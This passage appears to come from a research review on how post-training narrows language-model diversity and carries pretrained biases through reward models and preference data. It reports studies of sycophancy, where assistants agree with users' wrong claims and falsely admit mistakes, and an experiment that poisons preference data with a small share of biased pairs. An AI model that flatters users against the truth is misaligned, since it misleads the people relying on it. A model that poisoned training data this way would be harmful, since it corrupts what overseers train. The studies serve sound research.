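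The 15 tasks covered summaries, code, mathematics, instruction following, stories and contested questions. For each prompt, the researchers sampled 16 answers, removed any reasoning and compared only the final answers. The changes in average distance in meaning, as percentages of the base model's level, were:

| Route | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
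| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93 |

By the Vendi score, the effective number of different answers fell from about 3.4 to 1.8 on both of the longer routes. Variety in wording often rose instead. When the Think model wrote stories, its wording score rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while the distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The base model may have scored low on wording because it repeated itself within a story. By a different measure, variety in wording can fall sharply. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) grouped answers to 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by shared word pairs. It reports that ten samples from Qwen3-14B formed 9.3 groups on average before tuning and 3.6 after.

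The Think model lost the most variety on TruthfulQA and on PRISM, a set of conversations about values and contested topics, where about 78 per cent of the distance in meaning between answers disappeared. Yet when a classifier checked whether pairs of PRISM answers supported or contradicted each other, the model's score barely changed. Its answers had become more alike but still made incompatible claims. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether those incompatible claims reflected a range of views or incoherence.

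On many tasks, RL-Zero training changed the models very little, so its 93 per cent is weak evidence that reinforcement learning does little harm to variety. The RL-Zero models solved between 50 and 61 per cent of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, compared with 56 per cent for the base model and 93 per cent for Think. One exception was a model trained for longer on code, whose first-attempt success on the programming test HumanEval rose from 1.6 to 66.5 per cent. Its programs as a whole remained as varied as the base model's, though the correct ones were more alike.

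### Training data or training method

According to Karouzos and colleagues, the stage at which a model loses variety depends on its training data as well as the training method. The Think and Instruct models had the same kinds of training in the same order but lost most of their diversity at different points. Think was trained to imitate just two teachers, whose answers were probably similar, while Instruct's examples came from a wider range of sources.

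Instruct's SFT started from the Think model after its own SFT, so the 38 per cent loss is the net result of two rounds. The first cut diversity to 38 per cent of the base model's level, and the second raised it to 62 per cent. This is good evidence that SFT does not inherently reduce variety. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the number of teachers, because the Instruct data also left out reasoning traces and added examples of calling external functions. Retraining a collapsed model might also restore some variety regardless of the data.

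DPO removed more variety from Instruct than from Think, partly because Instruct had more left to lose. That doesn't fully explain the difference, because Instruct also lost a larger share of what remained, 23 of 62 points (37 per cent) compared with 4 of 38 (11 per cent) for Think. The two models were trained on different preference pairs, so the gap could come from the pairs or from the starting models. Training each SFT model on the other's pairs would help to separate these explanations.

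To test whether reasoning before answering caused the loss of diversity, the researchers made the Think models answer without reasoning. Diversity did not recover on most tasks, but it rose by a factor of 1.8 to 2.4 on the three summarization tasks, according to their detailed results, even though they report no recovery. The summaries also got much worse, so the added variety may have consisted largely of bad ones.

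Other pipelines lose variety at different stages. In the older OLMo-2, Khoriaty and colleagues found a decline at every stage, including the final reinforcement learning. Jang and colleagues found the same pattern when they asked OLMo-2 models to choose at random, for instance by simulating a fair coin. The average error against the requested distribution was 0.24 for the base model, 0.32 after SFT, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 for the final model.

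Another experiment added varying amounts of the difference between the SFT and base models' parameters to the base model. Adding 125 per cent of the difference raised the error to 0.41, compared with 0.32 at 100 per cent. The prompt stayed the same throughout, so the change in parameters must have caused the collapse. Not all further training has this effect. A version of Qwen2.5 with extensive further pretraining on code had a slightly lower error than its base model, while the instruction-tuned version's error was more than twice as high.

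Earlier studies traced the loss of variety to different stages. Kirk and colleagues (2024) found that RLHF made summaries less varied but, according to Skobelev and colleagues, saw no meaningful difference in instruction following. Later work attributed the loss of variety in reasoning to SFT and in storytelling to DPO. These findings are compatible if a stage's effect depends on its data and the model it starts from. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) likewise concludes that no stage has the same effect across all training recipes and model sizes.

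*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) reports that larger models can lose more variety in meaning. It proposes training the model to respond better to a given kind of content while keeping the mix of content close to what the model learned in pretraining. This largely prevented the loss.

### Fewer mistakes or fewer good answers

Some lost variety is welcome. A model that solves a problem in one way is less varied than a model that makes 16 different mistakes. On six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured diversity twice, once over all 16 answers and once over the correct ones. If training had only removed mistakes, the correct answers would be as varied as before. The share of the overall loss that remained among correct answers was:

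| Task | Loss that remained among correct answers |
|---|---|
| IFEval (obeying explicit constraints) | 83% |
| Mathematics, three test sets | 57–64% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 38% |
| HumanEval (programs) | under 10% |

On instruction-following tasks, the answers that disappeared were mostly good ones. Many different texts can satisfy a format constraint, and the tuned models produced a narrower range of them. On HumanEval, variety fell almost entirely because faulty programs disappeared.

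The HumanEval figure needs caution because the base model produced a working program for only about 23 of the 164 problems, even with 16 attempts at each, and the calculation requires at least two working programs per problem. When the researchers compared the structure of correct MBPP programs instead of their embeddings, the average distance fell from 0.93 for the base model to 0.59 for Think. The embedding-based code results therefore understate how much the tuned models had settled on particular solutions.

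Narrowing reduces the benefit of methods that sample repeatedly. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy on GSM8K by 24 percentage points, but added only 0.4 points for the Think model, whose answers were nearly all the same.

### Models that can no longer take the other side

A narrow range of default answers would matter less if users could still ask for something else. Dierking and colleagues tested whether they could, using everyday dilemmas from CDEval in which two possible actions express opposite poles of a value dimension. They used SFT to train GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 towards each pole of six dimensions, and also used DPO for GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF for Llama-3.1.

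Within a small fraction of the first pass through the SFT data, the models chose the trained pole on nearly all unseen questions, including those about work and family, which the training had left out. This happened even when the starting model had leaned towards the opposite pole.

The models then became harder to steer. A question counted as steerable if the model took each side when instructed to, and the share of steerable questions fell as training went on. With DPO and RLHF, this share fell faster when a smaller $\beta$ let the model move further from its reference. When steering failed, the model chose the side it had been trained toward, whichever side the prompt asked for. Steering worked for longer in free-form answers, so some models could still argue for a position they would no longer pick from two options.

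Dierking and colleagues tested whether the models could identify the action that expressed the requested value but did not choose it, or could no longer identify it. They asked the models to match actions to values, and matching failed on most questions where steering had failed. They then fine-tuned the most affected Llama models on matching questions alone. Steerability recovered from near zero to over 90 per cent, while the models largely kept their trained defaults. The quick recovery suggests that the knowledge was still in the network, although the similar wording of the matching and steering prompts may have helped.

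They also propose a way to prevent the default from collapsing. A developer specifies how often each perspective should appear, and training adds a penalty of strength $\lambda$ for departing from that target. For each prompt, the ideal share of perspective $s$ is then

$$p^*(s)\;\propto\;p_{\mathrm{RLHF}}(s)^{\,\beta/(\beta+\lambda)}\;q(s)^{\,\lambda/(\beta+\lambda)}$$

where $q$ is the target and $p_{\mathrm{RLHF}}$ is the share that ordinary training would produce. Suppose ordinary training would give one of two perspectives 92 per cent of the time at $\beta=0.1$, and the developer wants an even split. A penalty of $\lambda=0.1$ brings the share down to 77 per cent, and one of $\lambda=0.9$ to 56 per cent. The relative probabilities of answers within a perspective do not change. So far there are only preliminary tests of a practical version, on one model and in two settings.

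### When a model is too varied

A model that is less varied than its base model is not necessarily less varied than people. The two models that Skobelev and colleagues found to be more varied than people on programming problems were both instruction-tuned versions of Qwen.

A formula for the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers are the same, explains how fine-tuning can err in either direction. Let $p$ be the human distribution over answers, $q$ the distribution of a model fine-tuned on a sample of human answers, and $b$ the average of $q-p$ over repeated training runs. The expected collision probability is

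$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_a q_a^2\Big]=\sum_a p_a^2+\mathrm{Var}(q)+\sum_a b_a^2+2\sum_a p_a b_a$$

where $\mathrm{Var}(q)$ adds up how much each answer's probability varies between runs. The variance and the squared error can only make a model more repetitive. The last term is negative if the error favours answers that people rarely give, and it can outweigh the other two. If people split 60 to 40 and every run yields a model that splits 50 to 50, the collision probability is 0.50 instead of 0.52, so the model is slightly too varied.

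More human data reduces all three errors, but a small amount can make results worse. On one opinion survey, a Qwen model started close to the human level of repetition, became more than twice as repetitive as people early in fine-tuning, then recovered. Beyond about 3,000 examples, every model stayed within 10 per cent of the human level.

### Old favourites and new ones

If collapse came only from sharpening the base model's existing beliefs, the model's most likely answer would stay the same and become more probable. Asking for a random number tests this cleanly because no number is a better answer than another. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) calculated the exact probability of every answer 15 models could give when asked for a random number, before and after instruction tuning.

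Every model's output became less uniform after tuning. For numbers from 1 to 30, the tuned version of Gemma 3 4B gave 17 more than 99.9 per cent of the time, although its base model showed no preference for 17. The most likely number changed in 12 of the 15 models.

Many of these changes mean little, because the base model barely had a favourite. OLMo-2's favourite, 19, had a probability of 4.5 per cent, compared with 3.3 per cent under a uniform choice. The three base models furthest from uniform are more informative, and all three favoured 17. After tuning, one gave 17 in 96 per cent of its answers, but the other two switched to different numbers. Qwen3-1.7B went from choosing 17 about 18 per cent of the time to choosing 15 about 99 per cent of the time. Tuning can therefore overturn a clear preference while making a model's answers far less varied. Part of the change may come from the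 prompts, since the base models saw two worked examples and the tuned models saw none.

The same experiment also found that one pretrained habit grew stronger after tuning. Base models chose the lowest and highest numbers in a range only 30 to 60 per cent as often as the numbers between them, and tuned models almost never chose them. Tuned models also developed a new habit of avoiding round numbers. Between 1 and 100, base models chose multiples of ten nearly as often as uniform random choice would, but tuned models hardly chose them at all.

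A much broader comparison also suggests that tuning changes which answers models favour. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested how well models predict the choices of 208,000 people in psychology experiments. Tuned models did slightly worse than their base models in almost every comparison. If tuning had only made the models more certain of the same top answers, those answers would have matched people's choices as often as before, but they matched less often. Some of the change is probably intended, because people make reasoning errors that developers try to train out.

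The evidence on misconceptions fits entrenchment better. In the Olmo 3 study, at least one of the base model's 16 answers was correct on 28.5 per cent of TruthfulQA questions, but this fell to 19.3 per cent for Think and 19.6 per cent for Instruct. Taking the most common answer lowered accuracy even for the base model, so the most common answer was often wrong before any tuning. The researchers did not check whether the same wrong answers were the most common after tuning. In the FocalPO experiments, preference training improved the TruthfulQA results of Llama-3 and Mistral, so the decline is not general.

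*LLM Probability Concentration* suggests a different way the prior might persist, in which the base model already contains narrow distributions and tuning reaches them by teaching it to begin like an assistant, with words such as "Sure". To test this, researchers let a small tuned model supply single words whenever a 70-billion-parameter base model was uncertain. A few such words made the base model's later predictions about as concentrated as a tuned model's. But when a model is uncertain, it is often choosing what to say, so the small model may have supplied content as well as style.

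When GX-Chen and colleagues tested reinforcement learning with the numbers 1 and 2, most runs collapsed onto the number the base model was already more likely to produce. *Echo Chamber* (2025) pretrained small models on several mathematics datasets with different answer styles, and reinforcement learning then made one style dominant. In most runs this was the most accurate style, but changing the pretraining mixture could make a less accurate one dominant.

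*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studies an agent in an artificial world that had to switch to another tool after its habitual one failed. Whether training reinforced the habit or established the new action depended on the expected number of groups of attempts that included a success with the new action. If that action succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, about eight out of 1,000 groups of eight attempts will contain a success. At one in 10,000, the expected number is less than one, and training is likely to reinforce the habit. This threshold comes from a single kind of task and one family of algorithms, but in general, training a model only on its own attempts cannot reinforce an answer it never gives. Preference pairs written by other models avoid this limit, because the chosen answer can be one that the model would almost never have produced.

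## Pretrained values and biases that survive or grow in tuning

Tuning often replaces a model's favourite random number, but some other favourites seem to date from pretraining. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, separated the two kinds by rewording the question. For example, they asked a model 30 times to choose a random popular butterfly, then asked in 30 everyday settings, such as which well-known butterfly should go on a birthday invitation. They counted a model as biased on a question if it gave one answer in more than 65 per cent of its direct replies. They called the bias deep if that answer also recurred in the other settings, and shallow if it did not. After SFT, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 always answered "Monarch" when asked directly, and did so in 93 per cent of the other settings. It chose its favourite number, 42, in 73 per cent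 of direct replies but only 13 per cent of the other settings.

On 4,442 such questions, the base model had a deep bias in 9.8 per cent of cases and a shallow one in 8.0 per cent. After SFT, DPO and RLVR, those shares rose to 12.6 and 38.9 per cent. DPO alone raised the combined share from 35.8 to 46.2 per cent. Tuning added many shallow biases, which are tied to a particular wording, but few deep ones, which hold across settings. The SFT model favoured the same answer as the base model in 62 per cent of the deepest cases and 21 per cent of the shallowest, so deep biases were more often inherited.

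Vo and colleagues conclude that deep biases are harder to remove than shallow ones, because further fine-tuning for variety reduced deep biases by 4.5 percentage points and shallow ones by 10.3. But shallow biases were more than twice as common in the SFT model to begin with, so both kinds may have shrunk by about the same proportion.

### Reading values from reward scores

A reward model's biases matter more than a mostly harmless preference for monarch butterflies, because training pushes another model towards whatever the reward model scores highly. Developers usually build a reward model by training a language model to output a score instead of text. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the language model's values survive this conversion.

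One study tested ten leading reward models, each built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama, with questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer, which gave a complete ranking instead of a sample of replies. The researchers then looked up where two groups of words from a list validated by psychologists fell in the ranking. The groups were agency words, such as "freedom" and "success", which concern individual goals, and communion words, such as "love" and "family", which concern relationships.

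Across 27 versions of the question, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, while Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed in 27 further versions that asked for the worst thing ever, as expected if the scores reflect values rather than a general preference for certain words. The difference was medium-sized, at about 0.4 standard deviations. It was also relative, since communion words outnumbered agency words among the ten top-scoring tokens for both groups, by an average of 5 to 0 for Gemma-based models and 3.67 to 2.33 for Llama-based ones.

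A second word list, covering five moral themes, gave less consistent results. On the positive questions, Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher, and Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher. Only the difference for care clearly reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. Gemma-based models still ranked loyalty and sanctity words higher on that question, which suggests a bias toward the words themselves.

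### From reward scores back to the base model

The same split between agency and communion appeared in the log-probabilities of two of the underlying language models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, in both their pretrained-only and instruction-tuned versions.

To find out how important this difference was among all the differences between the models, Christian and colleagues treated Llama as if reward training had produced it from Gemma. An answer's implicit reward is then $\beta\log(q/p)$, where $p$ is its probability under Gemma and $q$ its probability under Llama. On its own, this ratio gives extreme scores to junk tokens that neither model would ever produce. They therefore weighted it by the answer's average probability:

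$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q-\log p)$$

A token with a probability of 3 per cent under Gemma and 30 per cent under Llama scores about 0.38. A token that is a thousand times more likely under Llama scores almost zero if its probability there is only one in a billion.

Of more than 85,000 shared tokens, "Freedom" had the highest score on the question about the greatest thing ever, and "Love" had the second lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" on this question in all 21 pairings of a Gemma 2 model with a Llama 3 model, and the gap generally grew with model size.

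### How much preference data removes the difference

The ten reward models came from various developers, so differences in their training data could explain some of the gap. Christian and colleagues therefore trained their own reward models from the instruction-tuned versions of the two small models, using identical preference pairs and settings.

With about 77,000 pairs, the gap between the Gemma- and Llama-based reward models was widest at the start, narrowed early, and levelled off about a third of the way through training without closing. A second dataset made it possible to vary the number of pairs from 13,000 to 106,000. The source of the pairs made little difference, but more pairs left a smaller gap, and removing most of it took roughly 100,000. Reward models built on Qwen, which leaned towards communion even more strongly than Gemma, still differed from the other two after 100,000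 pairs. Another group's Gemma- and Llama-based reward models had a large gap after more than 630,000 pairs, though the training method was designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text and may have preserved its values too.

These results show an inherited bias surviving tuning, but not growing. They also don't show that the bias resists contrary labels, because few ordinary preference pairs are likely to bear on whether freedom is better than love. A better test of resistance would train both models on pairs that consistently reward one of the two values and compare how much each model's preference shifts.

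A bias that survives in a reward model, even without growing, can entrench the same bias in a language model trained on its scores. If the reward retains a small multiple, $\alpha$, of its base model's log-probabilities, and the language model comes from the same base, the reward has the same form as one with typicality bias. The exact solution therefore raises the prior to the power $1+\alpha/\beta$. With $\alpha=0.05$ and $\beta=0.1$, a 60 to 40 split becomes 65 to 35 even if the raters had no preference. If both models came from a family with the opposite bias, training on the same labels would move the language model the other way.

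Christian and colleagues did not train a language model on their reward models, so the size of this effect is unknown. DPO avoids the effect when people label the pairs, because its implicit rewards start at zero. If a reward model labels them, its inherited values can enter through the labels.

### Cognitive biases after a swap of tuning data

In their cross-tuning experiment, Itzhak and colleagues studied a similar question for 32 cognitive biases. One is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences a later estimate. To measure it, the researchers asked a model what share of a budget to allocate, with and without first asking whether it intended to allocate more than 74 per cent. The normalized difference between the two answers gives a score from −1 to 1, where zero means no bias.

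They tuned OLMo-7B and T5-11B on each of two instruction datasets, Flan and Tulu-2, with three random seeds per combination. They then checked whether models with similar bias scores tended to share a base model or a tuning dataset. They measured this with the silhouette score, which is 1 for tight, well-separated groups and about zero for no grouping. The score was 0.104 when they grouped the models by base model, 0.028 by tuning data and 0.014 at random. The base model clearly mattered more than the tuning data, but even the groups by base model were loose. Publicly available versions of Llama-2 and Mistral, tuned by other developers, followed the same pattern.

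Itzhak and colleagues conclude that biases originate in pretraining and that tuning only adjusts them, but the scores for belief bias before tuning complicate this account. Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument's logic by whether its conclusion is believable. On logically valid arguments, neither base model's score was distinguishable from zero (0.04 for OLMo and −0.03 for T5). After each model's original tuning, the score was −0.32 for OLMo and 0.50 for T5. Most versions' scores kept the same sign when the researchers swapped the tuning datasets.

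The base model therefore influenced which way tuning would push, but it showed little bias for tuning to strengthen. The researchers suggest that pretraining creates a latent bias and tuning brings it out. That is possible, but a latent bias is hard to tell apart from any other property that makes two models respond differently to the same data. T5 and OLMo also differ in architecture, which the experiment counts as part of pretraining. Llama-2 and Mistral are closer in design, so their results are better evidence that architecture alone doesn't explain the effect.

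### When the tuning data addresses the value

In other experiments, tuning changed models' values quickly. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tracked the positions that Llama 3 and Qwen3 models took on 550 questions about contested topics, using a classifier to label each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed. When they fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38. Most of the change came in the first tenth of training. With Alpaca, a synthetic dataset of general tasks, the probability of a neutral answer barely changed, while that of a supportive answer rose by 0.15.

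Bhatia and colleagues report that preference training on UltraFeedback then changed little, because the chosen and rejected answers usually expressed similar values. But in their figures, support on climate change rose by 0.27 with SimPO, compared with only 0.01 with DPO. The SimPO rise is larger than the shift on immigration that they attribute to SFT on Alpaca. When they built synthetic pairs whose answers expressed different values, preference training changed the models' positions, and the result depended on the algorithm. This supports the view that an inherited value can survive preference training because the pairs contain no information about it.

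Liu, Xu and colleagues controlled both the starting preference and the data in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (October 2026). They used US survey questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, disagreed, and varied the share of training examples that gave the first group's answer from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten. They then trained three base models with SFT alone or with SFT followed by DPO, GRPO or both.

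On reworded versions of questions from the training data, every training path exaggerated the imbalance. If 70 per cent of the examples followed one group, the trained model agreed with that group more than 70 per cent of the time. Since most models were close to neutral before the final stage, this growth must have come from the data. The exaggeration was strongest after SFT and on paths ending in DPO, and weaker on paths ending in GRPO. It nearly disappeared when the models reasoned before answering.

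Liu and colleagues tested whether further training could remove a preference. They used SFT to create 11 versions of Llama-3.1-8B, ranging from complete agreement with the Republican majority to almost complete agreement with the Democratic one. A second round of SFT on a roughly balanced mixture brought every version back to neutral. DPO on a balanced mixture left each version close to where it started, and shifting the most partisan versions took a clear majority of opposing examples.

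The difference fits the two training objectives, since balanced data removes a lean under SFT but DPO's exact solution keeps it. In that solution, at $\beta=0.1$, about 61 per cent of the labels must oppose an answer to bring its probability from 99 per cent down to 50. DPO with balanced data therefore preserves a preference rather than entrenching it. With some starting models, paths that included GRPO could not restore neutrality under any mixture. GRPO learns from differences in reward among the model's own samples, so it gets little signal when they all give the same answer.

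Liu and colleagues' October study shows that targeted data can reset a recent preference, but not how much targeted data it would take to reset an old one. The success of their second SFT seems to contradict the claims of Itzhak and Christian and their colleagues that pretrained biases are hard to override, but Liu and colleagues trained on paraphrases of the test questions, whereas the other two teams used general-purpose data. The preferences that Liu and colleagues reset were also only one fine-tuning stage old, while a pretrained value may have support from millions of documents.

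A preference could still affect a model after later training had reversed it. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the finished models on answers opposed to their current preference. Among models that had gone through three stages, this changed 28 per cent of answers if the model had been Democratic from the start, but 83 per cent if later training had turned it from Republican to Democratic. Models that give similar answers can therefore differ in how easily they return to an earlier position.

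Preference training can also create a bias that was absent at earlier stages. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) tracked a preference for harmless options during the training of two 32-billion-parameter Olmo models. In the model that answers directly, the preference stayed flat from the base model through SFT, then jumped at DPO. In the model trained to reason at length, it stayed near the base level throughout. The first model's DPO pairs compared chat answers, while the second's compared strong and weak reasoning, so the content of the pairs, rather than DPO itself, probably caused the jump.

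### Bold text and lists

Formatting is easier to count than values, so it is a good case for studying how biases grow in tuning. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) made pairs of answers that differed only in one kind of formatting. GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with bold text 89.5 per cent of the time and the version with a list about 76 per cent.

They then built a reward model from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, after deleting every training pair that contained bold text or lists. It still preferred bold text in 57.5 per cent of 200 test pairs. For lists, the figure was 51.0 per cent, close to chance. They also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO on its own answers, using the one the reward model scored highest of five samples as the chosen answer and the one it scored lowest as the rejected answer. The model had already used bold text and lists often, and after DPO it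 used both more.

Part of this may be entrenchment. The reward model came from the same Llama model as the one in training, so it could have inherited a preference for bold text. Zhang and colleagues note that using the same base for both is recommended practice. But lists also became more common, although the reward model had almost no preference for them when the content was equal. If the model's better answers tended to contain lists, choosing those answers would have rewarded lists indirectly. The starting model had already been through instruction tuning, so we cannot tell from this experiment whether its formatting habits came from pretraining.

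Small amounts of biased data had a large effect on the reward model in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. Adding pairs that favoured lists, equal to 0.7 per cent of the dataset, raised the model's preference for lists from 51.0 to 77.5 per cent. Adding the same proportion of pairs that favoured bold text raised its preference for bold text from 57.5 to 88.0 per cent.

A reward model with both biases was used to train a second Llama model that had much weaker formatting habits. Several rounds of DPO, with fresh answers and an updated reference model in each round, increased the formatting far more than a single round on the same number of prompts. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, also increased it more than one round of DPO did. A feature can therefore grow during tuning without a strong starting habit if the reward keeps favouring it.

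In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) tested this more directly by taking models with no relevant bias and biasing only the preference data, toward mentioning the word "AI". They first checked that two small chat models did not tend to mention AI in their better answers. When an independent reward model picked the best of several samples, the chosen answers mentioned AI slightly less often as the number of samples grew.

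They then trained reward models on ordinary preference data mixed with pairs in which only the chosen answer mentioned AI. When such pairs made up 5 per cent of the data, picking the highest-scoring sample made the word more common, by about as much as with their original biased dataset. At 3 per cent, it had no such effect. Unlike picking samples, PPO changes a model's parameters. With the original biased dataset, it raised the rate from 10.0 to 21.4 per cent in one model and from 11.0 to 15.0 per cent in the other. The labels caused this increase, since there was no prior preference to entrench.

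A known formatting bias can be removed from a reward model. Zhang and colleagues split the reward into a quality score and a formatting score. Training fits the sum of the two to the labels and penalizes any correlation between the quality score and the amount of formatting. Preferences for bold text and lists fell from about 90 per cent to between 50 and 53 per cent, with little loss of accuracy. They also tried deleting all pairs with bold text or lists, which removed 57 per cent of their data and lowered the reward model's accuracy.

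Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, avoid retraining by finding the neurons whose activity tracks features such as length or exclamation marks and fixing each at its median value. This changed overall accuracy on reward-model benchmarks by less than one percentage point. Llama-3 models trained with DPO on the resulting labels had higher length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, up from 37.5 to 41.9 per cent with one reward model and from 37.8 to 39.5 per cent with another. Both remedies require a feature that a program can count, so neither applies to a preference for agency over communion.

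### Social and political bias before and after tuning

Tuning has mixed effects on social and political bias. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) reviews research in which base models tend to be fairly neutral on political questions and instruction-tuned models lean further left on both economic and cultural ones. Tuning may not have created this lean, because a base model that answers questionnaires almost at random would also appear neutral, and other work in the review finds political leanings in the pretraining data. Instruction-tuned models also favoured female and Black job applicants and disadvantaged applicants with disabilities, while base models showed much weaker effects.

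Preference training can reduce bias when the pairs target it. *BiasDPO* (Allam, 2024) used about 1,100 prompts on gender, race and religion, written partly with GPT-4's help, each with a neutral answer as the preferred one and a stereotyped answer as the rejected one. After training on these pairs, Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model with no earlier preference training, improved from 50 to 65 per cent accuracy on BBQ, a question-answering test for social bias.

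The best results came from identity preference optimization (IPO), a variant of DPO with the loss

$$\left(\log\frac{\rho(y_w)}{\rho(y_l)}-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

where $\rho$ is again an answer's probability relative to the reference model. The loss asks for the same gain in log-odds on every pair, 50 nats at Allam's best setting of $\beta=0.01$, whether the model originally favoured the chosen answer or the rejected one. In principle, it should therefore move models with opposite leans equally far.

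Allam picked the winning variant by its BBQ score, so the gain on that test is probably somewhat overstated. Some training pairs also taught the model to reply that a person's gender could not be determined, which resembles the correct answer to many BBQ questions, that the text does not give enough information. In open-ended writing, toxicity fell slightly overall but rose from 0.014 to 0.016 on prompts about race and from 0.047 to 0.061 on prompts about religion.

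Debiasing can also overshoot and create the reverse bias. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) used a stereotype score that is 50 when a model favours neither stereotypes nor their opposites. DPO steadily lowered Llama3-8B's score and, without careful settings, pushed it below 50. The original bias evidently did not prevent the model from learning the opposite one. SFT on equal numbers of stereotyped and anti-stereotyped examples rarely brought the score below 50. When every DPO label opposes stereotypes, training has to stop near a score of 50.

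Biases measured indirectly seem harder to remove. The 2026 review describes a study in which language models showed little open prejudice when a prompt mentioned race, but substantial prejudice when the text was in African American English. The effect was particularly strong in models trained with human feedback. Another study found that additional preference optimization reduced explicit bias but not implicit bias. Labellers can easily reject an openly prejudiced answer, but an indirect bias may appear only when someone compares answers to many prompts, and a preference pair contains only one. So the bias may survive because labellers never penalize it.

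### Bias over generations of models

When models learn from the output of earlier models, a small bias can build up over generations. Researchers first studied this process, called iterated learning, as a model of how languages evolve. Each learner forms a belief from the previous learner's output and then produces data for the next. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) describes the main theoretical result, which is that if the learners follow Bayes' rule, their beliefs converge to the prior they all started with.

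The proof is short. Let $P(h)$ be the prior probability of belief $h$ and $P(d\mid h)$ the chance that a learner who holds it produces data $d$. The next learner draws a new belief $h'$ from the posterior $P(h'\mid d)$. If beliefs in one generation are distributed according to the prior, then in the next generation they are distributed as

$$\sum_d P(h'\mid d)\sum_h P(d\mid h)P(h)=\sum_d P(h'\mid d)P(d)=P(h')$$

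The prior therefore reproduces itself, and as long as any belief can give rise to any other, all starting points lead to it.

Suppose every learner's prior favours the wrong one of two answers 60 to 40, and each learner receives one report from its predecessor that is accurate 90 per cent of the time. If the first learner is certain of the right answer, the chance that a learner believes the wrong one is 22 per cent after one generation, 54 per cent after five and 59 per cent after ten. The bias grows because less of the first learner's information remains after each generation, but the chance of error levels off at 60 per cent, the probability that the prior gives to the wrong answer.

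The bias can grow stronger if learners adopt the more probable answer instead of sampling from the posterior. When reports are only 55 per cent accurate, even a learner who receives the right answer still gives the wrong one a probability of about 55 per cent. Every learner therefore adopts the wrong answer, much as rounding a pseudo-label turns a slight preference into certainty.

*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) applies this theory to language models trained on their own text. It cites a 2024 proof that repeated self-training steadily amplifies prior biases if learning from examples in a prompt approximates Bayesian inference. In its own experiments, each generation trained on 50,000 passages of text from the previous one, far more than in typical experiments with people. The larger amount of text slowed the growth of bias but did not stop it.

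The theory assumes that every generation begins with the same prior and learns only from the previous generation. But in self-rewarding training, each round starts from the previous round's model, so the prior changes. New human labels would add evidence from outside the chain. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* also points out that neural networks are far from ideal Bayesian learners. Repeated training on their own output may make them forget the original data without settling on a stable prior.

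## How a reward for agreeing with users forms and grows

The biases described so far concern the model's own beliefs, but sycophancy also involves the user's, which may contradict them. Suppose a model names Canberra as Australia's capital 90 per cent of the time when asked neutrally, but only 60 per cent of the time when the user adds that the capital is probably Sydney. Training that made the model more certain of Canberra would probably make it agree with this user less often. Entrenched knowledge therefore doesn't produce sycophancy by itself. But training can also strengthen a separate tendency to endorse whatever the user has said, whether that is Sydney or Canberra.

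*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta tended to agree with users. Accuracy fell by up to 27 per cent when the user suggested a wrong answer, even though the user added "but I'm really not sure". When the user questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 per cent of questions. Ignorance doesn't explain all of this, because the assistants could identify who wrote 15 famous poems, yet often repeated the error when a user credited one to the wrong poet.

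### What human raters reward

To find out whether human labels encourage this, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 preference pairs from the helpfulness part of Anthropic-HH. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and how well they matched the user's views. A Bayesian logistic regression then predicted the rater's choice:

$$P(A \succ B)=\sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i\varphi_i\Big)$$

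$\varphi_i$ is 1 if answer $A$ has more of feature $i$, −1 if $B$ has more, and 0 if they are equal. The weight $\alpha_i$ measures how much the feature matters when the others stay the same. The regression correctly predicted 71.3 per cent of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. A single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by up to about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the most predictive one. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

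A small $\beta$ would magnify a slim preference for agreement, as it does other slim majorities. If raters prefer agreement 56 to 44 and $\beta$ is 0.1, a model that agreed 30 per cent of the time before optimization would agree 83 per cent of the time afterwards. But if the agreeing answer lost as much reward for being untruthful as it gained for agreeing, the two effects would cancel.

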